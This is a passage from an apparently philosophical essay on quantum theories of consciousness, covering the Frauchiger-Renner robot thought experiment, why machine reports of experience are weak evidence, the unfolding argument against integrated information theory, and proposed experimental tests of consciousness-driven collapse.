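The wording of a quantum computer's report is also a product of its design, as Steane shows with a thought experiment by Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner. Robot A looks at a quantum coin that shows heads with probability ⅓ and tails with probability ⅔. If it sees heads, it prepares a qubit as |0⟩, and if it sees tails, it prepares (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Robot B then looks at the qubit. Including the robots' memories in the labels, the state is

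(|heads⟩|0⟩ + |tails⟩|0⟩ + |tails⟩|1⟩)/√3

Operators outside the laboratories test whether each laboratory is in an equal superposition of its two possible states, with a plus sign between them. If A's program uses textbook quantum mechanics and registers tails, it predicts that B's laboratory is certain to pass, because the program sent an equal superposition.

This prediction is sometimes wrong. If A's laboratory fails its test, the two parts in which the qubit is 0 cancel, so B must have seen 1. B can see 1 only if A saw tails, and in that case A predicted that B's laboratory would pass. But B's laboratory, now definitely at 1, passes only half the time. A's laboratory fails in one run out of six, so both laboratories fail in one run out of twelve.

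A better program would allow for the chance that the operators will erase its memory of tails, and would make no prediction. Steane argues that a quantum computer will follow whichever argument its programmers chose. If they trained it instead, it will favour the argument that best served the training goals. We therefore can't settle how to interpret quantum mechanics by asking the machine.

The same problem affects a machine's reports of its experience. A machine trained on ordinary human writing would probably say that it sees one colour at a time, because people say so, while one trained on speculation about superposed minds might describe seeing red and green together. Either could say these things without ever having been in a superposition.

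People's reports also have causes, including the language they grew up with, and a report can be explained by its causes and still be true. But each of us can reason from our own experience that other people, who have similar brains, probably have similar experiences. This reasoning is weakest for a superposed mind, because such a mind differs from ours in the same way that is supposed to make its experience new.

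### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use the gap between behaviour and structure to attack theories that tie consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another. IIT is their main target. According to IIT, a network without feedback loops is never conscious. But a large enough network without loops can reproduce the outputs of any network with loops, as closely as you like. The argument has four premises:

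1. Science has to rely on physical measurements, which for consciousness means measurements based on people's reports.
2. For any network with loops, there is a network without loops that has the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart without measuring their internal activity.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some internal activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out which activity does.

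If the network without loops is conscious, theories that require loops are false. If defenders of these theories insist that it isn't conscious, no experiment could support the theories. Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the sound-processing part of someone's brain with a loop-free implant that sends identical signals to the rest. The patient would still report enjoying the sound of the rain. Doerig and colleagues also describe how to build a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory (IIT), it is smelling ham.

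They think functionalist theories avoid this problem, because a network without loops can still perform the functions that matter, such as broadcasting information. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) argues that the problem is much wider. Many systems differ internally but give the same reports, so if researchers treat reports and internal measurements as independent, most current theories are already false. A theory that infers experience directly from reports, as behaviourism does, avoids this result, but no report could contradict it.

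Other replies dispute the comparison between the two networks. *When philosophical nuance matters* objects that the argument describes functions too coarsely, so two networks could produce the same outputs and still differ in functions that matter. *Time consciousness* objects that the argument treats time as separate moments, with an input at one and an output at another, and ignores what happens continuously in between.

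The fourth premise seems the weakest. In ordinary people, structure and reports change together, for instance when they fall asleep. Researchers can therefore find an internal measure that tracks reports in people who can speak, then cautiously apply it to patients who can't. This isn't circular, though it becomes less reliable as the new system becomes less like a person. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, argue that if consciousness can change while reports stay the same, then we can't trust reports of experience, and IIT loses the evidence for its own axioms. The dispute continues, and ICREA's *moving consciousness science forward* summarizes a 2025 letter in Nature Neuroscience arguing that IIT isn't testable.

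For quantum theories, the classical imitation plays the role of the network without loops. If experience requires superposition or collapse, the imitation has no experience, yet its output is the same. This objection applies especially strongly to Neven and colleagues' theory. Engineers could add spare qubits to a quantum computer and repeatedly apply a Hadamard gate twice to each one. The machine's output would not change, but by Neven and colleagues' rule, each new superposition would add an experience. The objection also applies to Aaronson's condition, since a reversible machine could hold the same conversation as one that makes permanent records.

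Chalmers and McQueen's proposal is more testable, because experimenters can look for collapse without relying on reports, for instance by crossing and uncrossing the cables in Schrödinger's dyad. But someone could accept that feedback causes collapse and still deny that a pair of qubits has any experience.

### What a physics experiment can settle

Some attempts to test the role of consciousness in collapse have been too direct. Koch and Hepp imagined a person who looks at Schrödinger's cat with one eye while a stream of changing faces in the other eye keeps the cat out of awareness. They argued that if collapse requires consciousness, the cat's fate should stay open until the person notices it. Okón and Sebastián's *How to (Back Up or) Refute (certain) Quantum Theories of Consciousness* explains why looking for a result from before that moment wouldn't help. Suppose a sealed box contains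 a particle and a measuring device that records its result and the time, noon. Without any collapse, the device goes into a superposition of two results, but both parts record "noon". Someone who opens the box at three o'clock finds one result with a noon timestamp, whether the collapse happened at noon or at three.

In a 2006 experiment by Carpenter and Anderson, one person secretly set a device to report a quantum event correctly or incorrectly, and another read its display without knowing the setting. The display didn't change when the first person learned the answer, so Carpenter and Anderson concluded that measurement alone causes collapse. Okón and Sebastián reply that the second person had consciously seen the display, which is enough for collapse on the theories in question even if that person didn't know what it meant.

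One proposed test looks for interference in the particle and the device together. Seeing it repeatedly would mean that the device hadn't caused a collapse, which would count against Penrose's proposal if the device was heavy enough. If many different devices showed interference and people still saw definite results, something about people might be responsible, and consciousness would be one candidate. If interference failed to appear in a well-isolated box, that would instead suggest that devices cause collapse on their own.

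Chalmers and McQueen describe an interference test on an isolated human being as the ultimate version. Even if the person never showed interference, they say, this wouldn't decisively show that consciousness was responsible, because the person's mass, warmth or biology could be the cause. Many methods of isolating a system require temperatures at which the biology might break down.

The completed experiments at Gran Sasso, on microtubules and on Local Friendliness can each rule out some physics that a theory of consciousness needs. A theory that passes these tests still needs separate evidence for its claim about experience.

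Other theories of consciousness have this problem too. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a survey in which only 15% of experiments on theories of consciousness challenged a theory and only 7% tested more than one. They count a test of which systems are conscious among the most important tools the field lacks.

### Could a linked person tell us?

Testing a person linked to a quantum device would avoid some of these difficulties. We already accept that people have experiences, and nobody programmed the subject to talk about superpositions. The subject could also compare the session with ordinary life, as long as the operators didn't reverse the subject's memory of it.

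If the link carried only ordinary signals, the unfolding argument would apply to the quantum device as it does to the implant, because an ordinary computer could send the same signals and get the same reports. If the link carried entanglement, an ordinary computer in the device's place would record the state of the brain's qubits and destroy their interference, which might change what the subject said. The imitation would then have to include the brain as well as the device.

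Linearity limits how much superposition could change subjects' reports. Suppose the device is a single qubit, and subjects call 10% of sessions strange when it is definitely 0 and 10% when it is definitely 1. Putting the qubit into a superposition can raise the figure to 20% at most, and only if the different ways of arriving at "strange" interfere. If subjects never call a session strange when the qubit has a definite value, superposition can't make them do so. For a larger device, the limit is the sum of the percentages for all its definite states. Ten qubits have 1,024 such states, so even a tiny chance of "strange" in each would leave room for a large effect.

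If subjects consistently reported richer experiences with an entangling link than with the same link passing on only definite values, Neven and colleagues would take this as support for their conjecture. A functionalist could accept the result but would say that interference had changed how the brain processed information, and that this change explained the reports. Choosing between the two views would require a case in which they predict different experiences and the subject's report can show which prediction is right. The classical imitation suggests that no such case exists.
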